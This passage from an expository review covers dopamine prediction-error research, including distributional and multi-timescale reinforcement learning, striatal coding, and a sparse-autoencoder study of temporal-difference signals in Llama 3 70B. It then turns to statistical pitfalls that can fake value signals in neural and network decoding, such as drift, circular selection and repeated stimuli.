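A cell that signaled the juice itself would keep responding to it after training, and a cell that signaled only the value of the light would not be expected to pause later. The pause came more than a second after the light, and no other event marked that moment. To reproduce the pause, Schultz and colleagues gave their model a separate adjustable prediction for each moment after the light. They acknowledged that almost nothing was known about how the brain represents such intervals.

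Prediction errors also explain an older finding called blocking. Suppose a rat has learned that a light predicts food worth 10, and the experimenter then starts playing a sound with the light. The food produces an error of 10 − 10 = 0, so the sound gains no value, even though food follows it every time. Rats do behave as if the sound predicts nothing.

Later recordings compared dopamine responses with the theory more exactly. *Updating dopamine reward signals* describes a multistep task in which the expected sum of future rewards was highest in the middle. The monkeys' dopamine responses closely matched the errors that the theory predicted from step to step.

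The dopamine neurons described in 1997 all responded in much the same way, and their responses did not distinguish a piece of apple from a drop of juice. This was consistent with a theory in which all the cells share one prediction, the average of future rewards.

### How unequal learning rates produce many predictions

An average cannot distinguish a sure reward of 5 drops from an equal chance of 0 or 10. Distributional reinforcement learning, which computer scientists developed for artificial agents, keeps this information by using many units that each learn their own prediction, V. A unit corrects its prediction by a fraction α⁺ of each positive error and a fraction α⁻ of each negative one:

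V ← V + α⁺δ if δ is positive

V ← V + α⁻δ if δ is negative

For the cue that brings 0 or 10 drops, a unit with both fractions at 0.1 settles around 5, where errors of +5 and −5 cancel out. A unit with an α⁺ of 0.4 and an α⁻ of 0.1 settles around 8. At a prediction of 5, a reward of 10 raises its prediction by 0.4 × 5 = 2, but a reward of 0 lowers it by only 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, so the prediction climbs. At 8, the changes balance, because a reward of 10 raises the prediction by 0.4 × 2 = 0.8 and a reward of 0 lowers it by 0.1 × 8 = 0.8.

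What matters is the unit's asymmetry, τ = α⁺ / (α⁺ + α⁻), which is 0.5 for the even-handed unit and 0.8 for the other. Each unit settles where

α⁺ × (average amount by which rewards exceed V) = α⁻ × (average amount by which they fall short of V)

This point is called the τ-th expectile of the rewards. The 0.5 expectile is the mean. If the cue instead always brings 5 drops, a unit that predicts 5 has no prediction error, so every unit settles at 5.

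| Asymmetry (τ) | Prediction for 0 or 10 drops | Prediction for a sure 5 drops |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 2 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.8 | 8 | 5 |

Both columns average 5, but the patterns differ. Units with a high τ are "optimistic" only in the sense that their predictions lie towards the better possible outcomes, though never above the best one.

Units that respond only to the sign of an error, not its size, settle on quantiles instead. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, such a unit stops at the level that three-quarters of rewards fall below, because negative errors are then three times as common as positive ones, which offsets the larger α⁺. If the reward is either 0 or 10 drops, the optimistic units would all go to 10 and the pessimistic ones to 0. Expectiles are the more plausible code for dopamine neurons, because the neurons' firing depends on the size of the error.

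### Different responses to the same reward

Dabney, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, looked for this pattern in existing recordings from mice. In one task, the mice received one of seven amounts of liquid, chosen at random and ranging from 0.1 to 20 microlitres. For each of 40 dopamine neurons, the researchers estimated the reversal point, the reward size at which the cell's response switches from a pause to a burst. A cell's error is zero when the reward equals its prediction, so the reversal point indicates the prediction. If all the cells shared one prediction, they would reverse at the same reward size.

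Some cells switched from firing below their baseline to firing above it between the two smallest rewards, and others between the two largest. In response to a 5-microlitre reward, 13 cells fired significantly above baseline and 10 significantly below it. The reversal points, where cells made this switch, were consistent across trials. Estimates from one random half of the trials predicted those from the other half (a correlation of 0.58), which noise alone would not produce. Differences between mice don't fully explain the spread either, since in the mouse with the most recorded cells, 6 of 16 fired above baseline for 5 microlitres and 5 fired below.

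In the other task, three odours signalled a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of a fixed reward. If the reward is worth 10, the theory predicts that a unit with a τ of 0.8 settles at 3.1, 8 and 9.7 for the three odours, so its response to the 50% odour is about three-quarters of the way from its lowest response to its highest. A unit with a τ of 0.2 settles at 0.3, 2 and 6.9, which puts its 50% response only about a quarter of the way up. If all the cells shared one prediction, the 50% response would be at the same relative height in every cell, even if the mouse disliked risk.

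Dabney and colleagues found that 10 of 31 dopamine neurons were significantly optimistic and 9 were significantly pessimistic. They expected about three to qualify by chance. Nearby neurons that release the transmitter GABA probably supply the dopamine neurons with their predictions, and they varied in the same way.

Most of these cells came from different recording sessions, and a mouse may expect more reward on some days than others. The researchers measured general expectation by how much the mice licked before the reward. Licking rose and fell with dopamine firing within a session, but the optimistic cells did not come from sessions in which the mice licked more. Four neurons recorded at the same time in one mouse also differed from one another.

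### Could something else make the cells differ?

Varied reversal points don't establish a distributional code, because several kinds of cell without one could appear to have them. Dabney and colleagues tested a more specific prediction. A cell whose firing rises steeply for positive errors and falls gently for negative ones should be optimistic, and so should reverse at a larger reward. They fitted one straight line to each cell's responses above its reversal point and another to those below, and calculated τ from the two slopes. To avoid a correlation caused by shared noise, they took the slopes from one half of the trials and compared them with reversal points from the other half. Cells with a higher τ reversed at larger rewards, including among cells from the mouse that supplied the most.

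The table compares the distributional theory with the main alternatives they simulated.

| Explanation | Do reversal points seem to vary reliably? | Do cells with a higher τ reverse at larger rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| One shared prediction plus noise | No | No |
| One shared prediction, with a fixed bias in each cell and a limit on firing | Yes, falsely | No, at smaller ones |
| One shared prediction, with a bias that appears only at the reward | Yes | No |
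| Different asymmetries but one shared prediction, with a limit on firing | Yes, falsely | No |
| Distributional learning | Yes | Yes |

If the true response flattens as rewards grow, fitting straight lines to it could also produce the expected correlation as an artefact, even in cells that share one prediction. The researchers repeated the analysis with curves that flatten more strongly, and the correlation remained.

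The researchers also tried to recover the distribution of rewards from the cells' responses. They treated each neuron as encoding one expectile, taking τ from the slopes and the prediction from the reversal point, then used a computer to search for the distribution that best fit all the expectiles together. The decoded distribution had several peaks, roughly where the actual rewards were concentrated. Simulated cells with one shared prediction did not produce this shape, and neither did the real data after the researchers shifted the asymmetries.

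The decoder required the asymmetry in a cell's firing to match the asymmetry in its learning, and it relied on an earlier estimate of how reward value grows with volume. In the main analysis, it could only place rewards within the range that the mice had received. Removing this limit gave similar but more variable results. The analysis shows that the differences between cells fit the theory in some detail, but it doesn't test whether another part of the brain extracts the distribution from these cells.

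The recordings also came from mice that were already trained, so they could not show whether optimistic cells learn faster from positive errors. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* addressed this in the anterior cingulate cortex of monkeys. Neurons there had varied predictions that correlated with their asymmetries, as in the mouse dopamine cells. They also differed consistently in how fast they learned from positive and negative errors.

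Some of the evidence had been available for years. Researchers had found that dopamine neurons vary in how they scale positive and negative errors, but had treated this variation as incidental or as measurement error. The paper on one of the first experiments on reward probability mentioned the differences between cells only in a footnote. Researchers also usually averaged the cells together, which removes these differences.

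### Does the striatum hold the spread?

Dopamine neurons send their signals mainly to the striatum, so a learned distribution should appear there too. *An opponent striatal circuit for distributional reinforcement learning* (Lowet, Zheng and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature* in 2025) tested this using fixed and variable rewards with the same mean. Mice learned that two odours brought nothing, two brought exactly 4 microlitres of water, and two brought either 2 or 6 microlitres with equal chance.

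The mice licked equally for the fixed and variable rewards, and their faces, pupils and running did not differ reliably between the two, so a difference in neural activity was unlikely to reflect preference or arousal. Across 13,997 neurons from 12 mice, activity patterns were more alike for two odours with the same reward distribution than for two with the same mean reward but different spreads. A decoder trained to separate one fixed odour from one variable odour also worked above chance on the other pair, so it had learned more than which odour was present.

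The evidence from individual neurons was weaker. The researchers found fewer single cells that followed variance than the cells' responses to particular odours would produce on their own. The information about variance was instead in the pattern across the population.

Lowet and colleagues explain the pattern using the two main types of striatal neuron, D1 and D2 cells, which are named for their dopamine receptors. Bursts of dopamine strengthen the inputs to D1 cells, and dips strengthen the inputs to D2 cells. In their model, D1 cells therefore learn optimistic predictions and fire more as those predictions rise, while D2 cells learn pessimistic predictions and fire less as those rise. For example, a D1 cell with a τ of 0.8 might fire at a rate equal to its prediction, and a D2 cell with a τ of 0.2 at a rate equal to 8 minus its prediction.

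| Reward | D1 firing | D2 firing | D1 minus D2 | D1 plus D2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 8 | −8 | 8 |
| Always 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 or 6 | 5.2 | 5.2 | 0 | 10.4 |

In this simplified example, the difference between the two cells' firing follows the mean reward, and their sum reflects the spread. Average firing across cells can therefore be a misleading guide to the mean, because it rises for the variable reward even though the mean is no higher. In the mice, average firing was slightly higher for variable rewards. Separate recordings from D1 and D2 cells fitted the model, and switching each type on or off changed the mice's licking roughly as the model predicted.

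Lowet and colleagues destroyed many of the dopamine inputs on one side of the brain in five mice before training. On that side, the striatum distinguished fixed from variable rewards less well than on the other, but it distinguished rewarded from unrewarded odours just as well. The first result supports a role for dopamine in learning the spread of rewards, but the second fits poorly with the older theory that the striatum learns the mean from dopamine. The researchers offer three possible explanations for the second result: some dopamine neurons survived, the information arrived from the healthy side, or learning the mean does not require dopamine.

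### Rewards that come sooner or later

A single number for the value of a future reward can be the same for a small reward that comes soon and a larger one that comes later. With a discount factor of 0.8 per second, a reward of 10 in one second and a reward of 12.5 in two seconds are both worth 8 now. A second unit with a discount factor of 0.5 would value them at 5 and about 3.1. The ratio of the first unit's value to the second's is 1.6 for the earlier reward and 1.6² = 2.56 for the later one. This ratio depends only on the delay, so the two values together show both when the reward will come and how large it is.

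Masset, Tano and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-timescale reinforcement learning in the brain*, looked for such differences in 50 dopamine neurons from eight mice. Four odours signalled water after 0.6, 1.5, 3.75 or 9.375 seconds. Most cells responded less to odours that signalled longer delays, but some responses fell steeply with delay and others gently. The researchers could use the whole population's responses to decode roughly when the mouse expected water, and did so better than with a model that gave all cells the same discount factor. Neurons' discount factors also correlated between this task and another, which suggests that the discount factor is a lasting property of the cell.

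These findings may also explain the impatience formula that Kable and Glimcher used for delayed money, amount / (1 + k × delay). Standard temporal-difference learning multiplies value by the same factor for each second of delay, which gives a differently shaped curve. But Kurth-Nelson and Redish (2009), in *Temporal-Difference Reinforcement Learning with Distributed Representations*, had shown that many such learners with different discount factors can together follow the formula. If the discount factors γ are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average of γ^t after a delay t is exactly 1 / (1 + t), which is the formula's discount when k = 1. So a formula can describe an animal's choices well without describing any single cell.

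Sousa, Bujalski and colleagues (2025), in *A multidimensional distributional map of future reward in dopamine neurons*, studied reward size and delay together. Suppose one cue brings either a small reward soon or a large one later, and another brings either a large reward soon or a small one later. Both cues have the same spread of sizes and the same spread of delays, but most animals would prefer the second. Only a code for the joint distribution, meaning how likely each combination of size and delay is, distinguishes the cues. Sousa and colleagues propose that dopamine neurons provide such a code and adapt it to the rewards available. Their evidence comes from only 43 identified dopamine neurons in six animals, and two of the animals supplied 29 of those neurons.

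### Is it really a prediction error?

All these proposals keep the prediction error and change what the prediction contains. Other researchers doubt that dopamine carries a reward prediction error at all. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues argued that dopamine in mice instead signals what causes what, and that animals learn this by looking back from a reward to the events before it. Suppose a light comes on 100 times and juice follows 50 times, but juice never arrives without the light. The light predicts juice only half the time, but an animal that looks back from each drop finds that the light always came first, which makes the light a good candidate for the cause.

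Many experiments cannot separate the two accounts, because a cue that reliably predicts reward is usually also its apparent cause. In 2025 Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues replied with an experiment that gave mice extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less after the original cue and their dopamine response to it shrank. When another cue preceded the extra rewards, neither the licking nor the dopamine response changed. Qian and colleagues found that temporal-difference learning explained these results and the causal model did not. But their explanation depends on how the temporal-difference model represents the time between trials, which leaves some room to adjust the theory to fit the data.

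More recently, Mesa (2026) reports in *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit* that Uchida's team stimulated D1 neurons in the striatum and saw a burst in dopamine neurons followed by a delayed dip. If D1 activity carries predicted value, this response approximately subtracts the earlier value from the current one, which is the part of the temporal-difference error that does not depend on the reward itself. The response appeared even in untrained mice. Namboodiri told Mesa that the result does not totally rule out his account, which also involves a difference between the present and previous states. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that the circuit computes a difference than that the difference is between values.

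Some dopamine activity reflects importance. Schultz and colleagues found that new stimuli activate the neurons for a few presentations, whether or not reward follows. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* (Schultz, 2010) reports that the largest share of neurons respond to reward, followed by physical salience, risk and punishment. Dabney and colleagues excluded the first 200 milliseconds after each reward because the click of the feeder produced a burst whatever the reward's size. Including that burst would have made the cells seem to reverse at smaller rewards and therefore look more pessimistic. Their result therefore applies to a later part of the response, and measuring the whole response would mix value with salience.

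Dopamine neurons also respond in ways that simple reward learning does not predict. *Recent advances in understanding the role of phasic dopamine activity* describes experiments in which an animal first sees stimulus A followed by stimulus B, with no reward. The animal then learns that B alone predicts reward. When A appears again, dopamine neurons respond to it, although reward never followed A. In the basic temporal-difference model, A should be worth nothing, because there were no prediction errors to learn from when B followed A. The animal must have learned without reward that A leads to B.

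This shows that the prediction can draw on knowledge of how events are connected, much as the reversal of value signals in the monkey caudate did. It does not show that dopamine caused the connection to be learned. *The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors* (2025) examines whether dopamine prediction errors also support learning associations beyond value.

Dopamine neurons also don't all treat rewards as interchangeable, contrary to what the 1997 account suggested. *Reward Bases* reports preliminary evidence that some of them carry errors mainly for one type of reward. *Distributional coding of associative learning in discrete populations of midbrain dopamine neurons* (Avvisati, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2024) reports that signals about reward and about the animal's behaviour are spread unevenly across groups of these cells. Dopamine neurons may therefore differ from one another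 for several reasons. The link between asymmetry and reversal point is the best evidence that optimism is one of them.

### Networks trained to predict a spread

Researchers can build a distributional code into an artificial network, so they know it is there. The agent that Dabney and colleagues trained on Atari games had 200 value predictors for each action, with asymmetries spaced evenly between 0 and 1. It chose the action with the highest average prediction, so the spread of the predictions did not directly affect its choices. Even so, agents of this kind often learn to play much better than agents that predict only the mean.

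One reason may be that predicting the spread of rewards forces a network to represent more of the differences between its inputs. In a small experiment, a network was given a picture of a dog or a bird and had to predict the reward that followed. A dog led to −1 or +3 with equal chance, and a bird always led to +1. Both have a mean of 1, so a network trained to predict the mean could give the same output for both, and its final hidden layer did not separate them. A network trained to predict the distribution did separate them. When dogs later began to bring +3 every time, this network learned the new value much faster than the one trained on the mean. Most of this advantage vanished when pictures of planes and ships replaced the dogs and birds, which supports the explanation.

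A probe for expected reward would give the same reading for both animals in either network. Suppose three units hold the predictions 2, 5 and 8 for a gamble and 5, 5 and 5 for a sure reward. A probe that averages the predictions gives 5 for both. A probe with weights of −1, 0 and 1 gives 6 for the gamble and 0 for the sure reward. Someone who used only the first probe could correctly report that the network represents expected reward but miss that it also represents risk.

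Finding a signal for risk also would not show that an agent avoids or seeks risk. The Atari agent's activity contains the spread of possible returns, but the agent acts on their mean. An agent could use the same predictors to become cautious or bold without learning anything new, by giving more weight to the pessimistic or the optimistic ones.

### Prediction errors in a language model

*Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2024) investigates whether Llama 3 70B computes temporal-difference errors when it learns a task from rewards listed in its prompt. Llama 3 70B is an open-weight language model that learned to predict text, and nobody built value predictors into it.

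In the first task, the model chose left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. It played 100 runs of 30 rounds each, with random choices in the first seven rounds of each run. It often found the best route, while a smaller Llama model with 8 billion parameters did no better than chance. A learner that takes future rewards into account fitted the large model's choices better than one that uses only the next reward, and much better than a rule of repeating earlier choices.

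Each hidden state in this model contains 8,192 numbers, and a single number often helps represent several concepts. The researchers therefore trained sparse autoencoders, small networks that rebuild a hidden state from a list of features, only a few of which are active at a time. They then compared each feature with the prediction errors of a standard reinforcement-learning model fitted to Llama's choices. The best-matching feature, in layer 34 of 80, had a correlation of 0.58 with those errors. Its activity jumped when a reward or a transition changed without warning, as a prediction error should. A feature chosen in advance would probably have had a lower correlation, because this one was picked as the best of many.

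Setting this one feature to zero made Llama's choices significantly worse. Zeroing the feature in the same layer that correlated least with the error did not worsen the choices' fit to the learning model. That comparison rules out damage from the rebuilding process, but the second feature may have been inactive during the task, in which case zeroing it would do nothing. A feature that was equally active but tracked something else would have been a fairer control.

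In a second task, the model read the moves and rewards of artificial agents learning to cross a five-by-five grid, and had to predict their next moves. It predicted the same moves better when the prompt gave the true rewards than when it gave random ones, so it was using the rewards and not just continuing a pattern of moves. Four features from layer 40 onwards correlated with the agents' reward prediction errors at 0.75 or more. Removing them made the model's predictions worse and weakened later signals for the value of each action. The myopic error, which ignores future rewards, also correlated strongly with features in the model, so these features may partly track surprise about the next reward alone.

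The last task had no rewards. Llama read a list of names generated by a random walk around a network of three tightly linked groups, and predicted the next name. Temporal-difference learning works here too, if the learner predicts how often it will visit each place instead of how much reward it will get. Features in the model correlated with this learner's errors at up to 0.60, compared with 0.18 for ordinary surprise about the next step. Removing the best-matching feature lowered the model's accuracy from 24.3% to 18.9%.

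The graph task makes it harder to interpret the other two tasks as evidence of value. Demircan and colleagues found error signals both with and without rewards, so Llama may use a general method for predicting the future and apply it to reward when the prompt contains some. Research on dopamine and associations beyond value raises a similar possibility. To show that an error concerns value, an experimenter would have to change what an outcome is worth to the model while keeping it equally predictable.

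These experiments also could not have revealed a distributional code in the language model. In the first task, the same choices always led to the same reward until the rules changed, so optimistic and pessimistic units would have settled on the same predictions, as with the sure 5 drops. The researchers also selected the feature that best matched an error based on the mean, which would have tended to exclude optimistic or pessimistic features. A better test would use random rewards with equal means and look at many features together, as Lowet and colleagues did with neurons.

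A positive result alone would not show that a language model uses the mechanism proposed for dopamine. The model learns to give a probability to every possible next word, including the numbers that might follow "you win". This could lead it to represent a range of possible rewards, whether or not it learns from positive and negative errors at different rates. Evidence for the dopamine mechanism would have to show that features with higher reversal points also respond more steeply to positive errors than to negative ones, as Dabney and colleagues found for neurons in mice.

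## Can decoding find a value signal that is not there?

*Neurons in the mouse brain correlate with cryptocurrency price* (Meijer, 2021) reports that 70.5% of 40,010 mouse neurons correlated significantly with the price of Bitcoin. Meijer took public recordings from 58 mice and matched each neuron's firing, minute by minute, to the price at the time. When he replaced the price with random numbers, only 4.9% of the neurons passed the same test at the 5% level. The price and the firing rates both changed slowly, and standard tests produce many false positives when both variables do. Learned values also change slowly, so the same tests can find value signals that are not there.

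Slow drift is one of several ways a careful-looking analysis can find a value signal where there is none. Neuroscientists have worked out how these errors arise and how to guard against them, and each can also occur in research on artificial networks.

### Why unrelated series correlate

Suppose two people each toss a coin eight times and keep a counter, adding one for heads and subtracting one for tails. The table shows one possible result.

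| Toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter A | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Counter B | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

The tosses have a correlation of −0.33, but the counters have a correlation of 0.70. Both people happened to get more heads than tails, and each counter includes the effect of every earlier toss, so both counters drift upwards. Statisticians call such a series a random walk.

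An ordinary significance test assumes that trials are independent. With 200 independent trials, a correlation stronger than 0.14 in either direction would arise by chance only 5% of the time. But Philip Ernst, Larry Shepp and Abraham Wyner proved in 2017 that the correlation between two long, independent random walks has a standard deviation of nearly 0.5, so most pairs would look significant. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, because with 800 trials the threshold falls to 0.07 while the correlations between random walks stay just as large.

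Measured firing rates drift for many reasons, some of them mechanical. In an example from The Transmitter's *Nonsense correlations and how to avoid them*, an electrode slips and stops picking up a neuron after the first 100 trials. If a stimulus was more likely to appear on the left during those trials, the neuron will seem to respond to that probability.

### Action values in unrelated neurons

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, argued that drift undermines the evidence for action values in the striatum, including that of Samejima and colleagues. They simulated an animal learning which of two actions brought more reward over four blocks of trials, and calculated its two action values on every trial. They tested whether various neurons correlated with exactly one of these values, the usual criterion for an action-value neuron. Slightly fewer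 than 10% of neurons should pass by chance.

| Activity compared with the simulated values | Classified as action-value neurons |
|---|---|
| Simulated neurons that do follow one action value | 42% |
| Simulated neurons whose firing rates are random walks | 42% |
| Motor cortex of an awake monkey | 36% |
| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |
| Striatum and a neighbouring area in rats doing a different experiment | 43% |

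The standard analysis could not distinguish real action-value neurons from random walks. The rats in the last row were learning a task, so their neurons may have followed some real value, but they could not have followed the values of a simulated animal. Doubling the number of blocks did not help. Researchers in two earlier studies had tried to correct for drift, but Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein found that both corrections still let through many unrelated neurons.

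Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein proposed two remedies. One is a permutation test, which checks whether a neuron correlates more strongly with the values from its own session than with values from other sessions. Drift should produce equally strong correlations with both. In simulations, the test identified 29% of the real action-value neurons. It also flagged about 10% of the random walks, the rate expected by chance. They then applied it to recordings in which other researchers had reported action values. At a stricter threshold of 1%, ordinary regression classified 32% of the neurons as action-value neurons, while the permutation test classified only 3.6%. The permutation test is less sensitive, but the loss of sensitivity in the simulations seems too small to explain such a large drop.

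The other remedy is to change the experiment. The experimenter mixes four settings of the reward probabilities at random, instead of keeping one setting for a whole block, and marks each with its own colour. The reward probabilities on one trial then don't predict those on the next. In a simulation of this design, 59% of real action-value neurons passed the test and only 8.5% of random walks did. The experimenter has to compare firing with the true reward probabilities, because values estimated from the animal's behaviour change slowly even when the trials are mixed.

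Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein also raised a problem unrelated to drift. They simulated an animal that learned a policy directly, without calculating any values, and neurons whose firing tracked its probability of choosing one action. The standard analysis classified 38% of these as action-value neurons. The probability of choosing an action tends to rise with that action's estimated value and fall with the other's, so a policy neuron should correlate with both. But spike counts are noisy, and often only one correlation is significant. The analysis then treats the other as zero and classifies the neuron as representing a single action's value.

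### A reply from rats in a maze

Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, responded by reanalysing their own recordings from 27 rats that had chosen between two arms of a maze for water. They used four tests designed to allow for drift. In three of them, the share of neurons carrying action-value signals remained above chance in every area examined except one part of the striatum. The share was somewhat lower in the fourth, the permutation test, but still above chance in several areas, including other parts of the striatum, the OFC and the hippocampus.

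Shin and colleagues consider the permutation test too strict for experiments like theirs. The better arm always switched at the start of a block, and blocks lasted about 40 trials, so the values in one session closely resembled those in another or were nearly their mirror image. A neuron that tracked value would also correlate with values from other sessions, so it might fail the test. This is a fair objection, but it means only that the test may miss real value signals, and it is no reason to doubt the signals that passed.

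Shin and colleagues prefer phase randomisation, which splits a neuron's activity into fast and slow waves, shifts each wave by a random amount and adds them together again. This produces an artificial neuron with similar drift but no relation to the task. When they tested the method on simulated neurons, they got about the expected 5% of false positives. Harris (2020), in *Nonsense correlations in neuroscience*, found far too many false positives with the same method. The difference may come from the kind of drift each study simulated. Shin and colleagues' neurons drifted like smoothed noise, while Harris's also shifted to new levels at random times, as real recordings may do when an electrode moves.

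To test whether neurons followed only policy, Shin and colleagues compared their activity with both the sum and the difference of the two action values. A neuron that follows only policy should track the difference but not the sum. Depending on the brain area, between 26% and 63% of the action-value neurons tracked the sum, so policy alone does not explain the results. Most neurons seemed to carry a mixture of signals. The reanalysis makes it likely that the striatum contains information about action values, but gives less support to the idea of a distinct class of neurons that each carry a single action value.

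### Testing a decoder on slow data

Researchers often check a decoder by training it on some trials and testing it on others, a method called cross-validation. It works poorly when activity drifts. If the decoder is tested on trial 57 and trained on trials 56 and 58, the training data already include nearly the same activity paired with nearly the same value.

Harris simulated sessions of 200 trials with 10 neurons whose activity drifted and had no relation to behaviour. Harris then tested whether this activity predicted either a variable that switched between two levels every 50 to 70 trials or one that drifted smoothly, like running speed. The table shows how often the activity appeared to predict each variable.

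| How the trials were divided | Switching variable | Smooth variable |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 100% | 100% |
| Into runs of consecutive trials | 54% | 92% |
| Training trials always before test trials | 1% | 61% |

The most reliable method in these simulations requires the experimenter to generate one of the variables at random. The experimenter then uses the same rule to generate many alternative sequences, called pseudosessions, and checks whether neural activity predicts the real sequence better than it predicts the alternatives. *Conditional Randomization Tests for Behavioral and Neural Time Series* (Harris and Miller, 2023) extended this kind of test to experiments in which the stimuli depend on what the animal did earlier.

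Learned values depend on the animal's choices, so the experimenter cannot simply generate them. The usual alternative is to compare sessions, which reduced the share of Meijer's "Bitcoin neurons" to 5.6%. Harris warns that this comparison can still mislead if some sessions are better than others. For example, if recording quality and the animal's performance both decline over several days, they will correlate across sessions.

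Pseudosessions can also show how much of a decoder's score comes from drift. In *Brain-wide representations of prior information in mouse decision-making*, Findling, Hubert and colleagues (2025) decoded how strongly a mouse should expect a stimulus on the right, which changes slowly over a session much as a learned value does. In one session, 160 OFC neurons gave an R² (the share of the variation that the decoder accounts for) of 0.35. The typical pseudosession gave about 0.07, so drift could not explain the remaining 0.28. *VTA dopamine neuron activity produces spatially organized value representations* describes a similar test for value that takes its alternative sequences from stretches of other sessions.

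### Choosing the best and reporting the best

In *Puzzlingly High Correlations in fMRI Studies of Emotion, Personality, and Social Cognition*, Vul, Harris and colleagues (2009) jokingly offered to sell readers a list of stocks whose prices had a correlation of −0.87 with the temperature on an Alaskan island. They had compared the temperature with 3,315 stocks over 10 trading days, kept those with the strongest correlations and averaged them. With so many stocks and so few days, some were bound to match the weather by chance.

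Vul and colleagues argued that many brain-imaging papers contained the same error. In 28 of the 53 papers whose authors answered their questions, researchers had searched the brain for points where activity correlated with a trait such as anxiety, then used the same data to report how strong the correlation was. Vul and colleagues had become suspicious because the reported correlations were higher than the measurements should allow. If repeated personality tests correlate with each other at 0.8 and repeated scans at 0.7, even a perfect relation between brain and personality would appear as a correlation of only about √(0.8 × 0.7) = 0.75, and many papers reported higher correlations than that.

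Yarkoni (2009), in *Big Correlations in Little Studies*, agreed that the correlations were inflated but mainly blamed small samples combined with strict thresholds. In a study of 16 people with a significance threshold of 0.001, only correlations stronger than about 0.74 pass. If the true correlation is 0.3, the study will either miss it or greatly exaggerate it. On this view, a stricter threshold reduces false discoveries but exaggerates the correlations that pass even more.

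Selecting which data to analyse can also make a decoder's accuracy misleading, even when the decoder seems to be trained and tested on separate data. In *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (2009), Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues analysed scans of people who judged whether pictured objects were animate or whether they were pleasant. They first used all the scans, including those later used for testing, to select points in the brain whose activity differed between any two conditions. They then trained a decoder on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. It identified both the type of object and the type of judgement more than 90% of the time, and it did just as well when they replaced the scans with random numbers.

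The researchers split the data too late, after they had already used the test data to select the points. When they selected the points without the test data, the decoder's accuracy on random numbers fell to 50%, the level of guessing. With the real scans, accuracy for the type of judgement also fell to chance, but accuracy for the type of object stayed at about 75%. Circular selection had therefore exaggerated a real signal for the type of object and created a false one for the type of judgement, and nobody could have told from the original scores which signal was real.

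Kriegeskorte and colleagues found at least one circular analysis in 57 of the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008. They did not conclude that all these papers were wrong, because a paper's main claim may not depend on its circular analysis. Researchers can avoid the problem by choosing the brain region based on anatomy, or by using one part of the data to select points and another part to measure the effect.

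### Seventy teams and one set of scans

Even without circular selection, researchers have to make many decisions about how to clean scans, align brains and set thresholds. In *Variability in the analysis of a single neuroimaging dataset by many teams*, Botvinik-Nezer, Holzmeister and colleagues (2020) examined how much these decisions matter by asking 70 teams to test the same nine hypotheses on the same scans. The scans came from 108 people who did one of two versions of a risky decision task (*Statistical inference for same data meta-analysis in neuroimaging multiverse analyzes*). No two teams analysed the scans in the same way.

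Several of the hypotheses were about value. For example, the teams had to say whether activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex rose with the size of a possible gain. 37% of teams said yes for one version of the task, and 21% did for the other. The teams largely agreed about only four hypotheses. The share saying yes was 84% for one about losses in the same region and 6% for each of three about the amygdala. It was between 21% and 37% for the other five.

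The teams' results were more alike than their answers. *Go Figure* points out that many teams' brain maps correlated strongly before they applied thresholds. If the threshold is 3.1, a team that calculates 3.0 will say no and a team that calculates 3.2 will say yes, although their results are nearly the same. The study is therefore weaker evidence that brain scans are unreliable than the yes-or-no answers suggest. But it does show that a researcher who tried several reasonable analyses could often have reported either answer. Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues recommend running several analyses and reporting them all.

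### Recognising the picture

Many experiments repeat the same pictures to collect more data. If the same picture appears in both training and test trials, a decoder can learn to match the picture to its label without learning anything about the category or value the label stands for.

Kilgallen, Pearlmutter and Siskind (2025), in *The Repeated-Stimulus Confound in Electroencephalography*, studied the effect in a public dataset of electrical recordings from the scalp. Ten people had each seen 72 images from six categories, with every image shown 72 times. Of the 19 papers that used these recordings, 18 appeared to have trained and tested decoders on responses to the same images. Kilgallen and colleagues repeated the experiments from seven of the papers and tested each decoder on responses to both its training images and new ones. They estimate that testing on the training images had inflated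 accuracy by 4.46% to 7.42%.

The error inflated measured accuracy more for the more accurate decoders, so it also affected comparisons between methods. In six of these papers, researchers had reported improvements over the original decoder, but these appeared to vanish when the decoders were tested on new images.

The decoders could also learn meaningless categories. When Kilgallen and colleagues sorted the images into arbitrary groups, the decoders still predicted the groups for images that had appeared in training. Suppose a decoder identifies the image on 20% of trials and picks at random among six groups on the rest. It will be right 20% + 80% × 1/6 = 33% of the time, twice the rate expected by chance. The same could happen with value if each snack or picture keeps the same value throughout an experiment. Testing the decoder on items left out of its training avoids this problem.

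### The same errors in a network

A trained language model has some advantages over a brain. Its weights stay fixed while it reads, no electrode slips, and a researcher can start every prompt from the same state. But its hidden states still drift within a long text. Neighbouring words have similar hidden states because they share most of their context, and how well a conversation or game is going also changes slowly. If words from the same conversation appear in both the training and test sets, a probe can succeed by identifying the conversation.

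Keeping each conversation entirely in one set prevents this. The permutation test also carries over, since a probe that reads value should match the values in its own conversation better than those in others. If every game in a dataset starts badly and ends well, a probe that only tracks how far the game has gone would correlate with value, but it would match the values from other games just as well.

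Drift can also affect comparisons between versions of a model saved during training. Reward usually rises as training goes on, and so do many other quantities, such as the size of some weights. A correlation with reward across 50 versions from one training run may therefore be no more informative than the correlation between mouse neurons and the price of Bitcoin.

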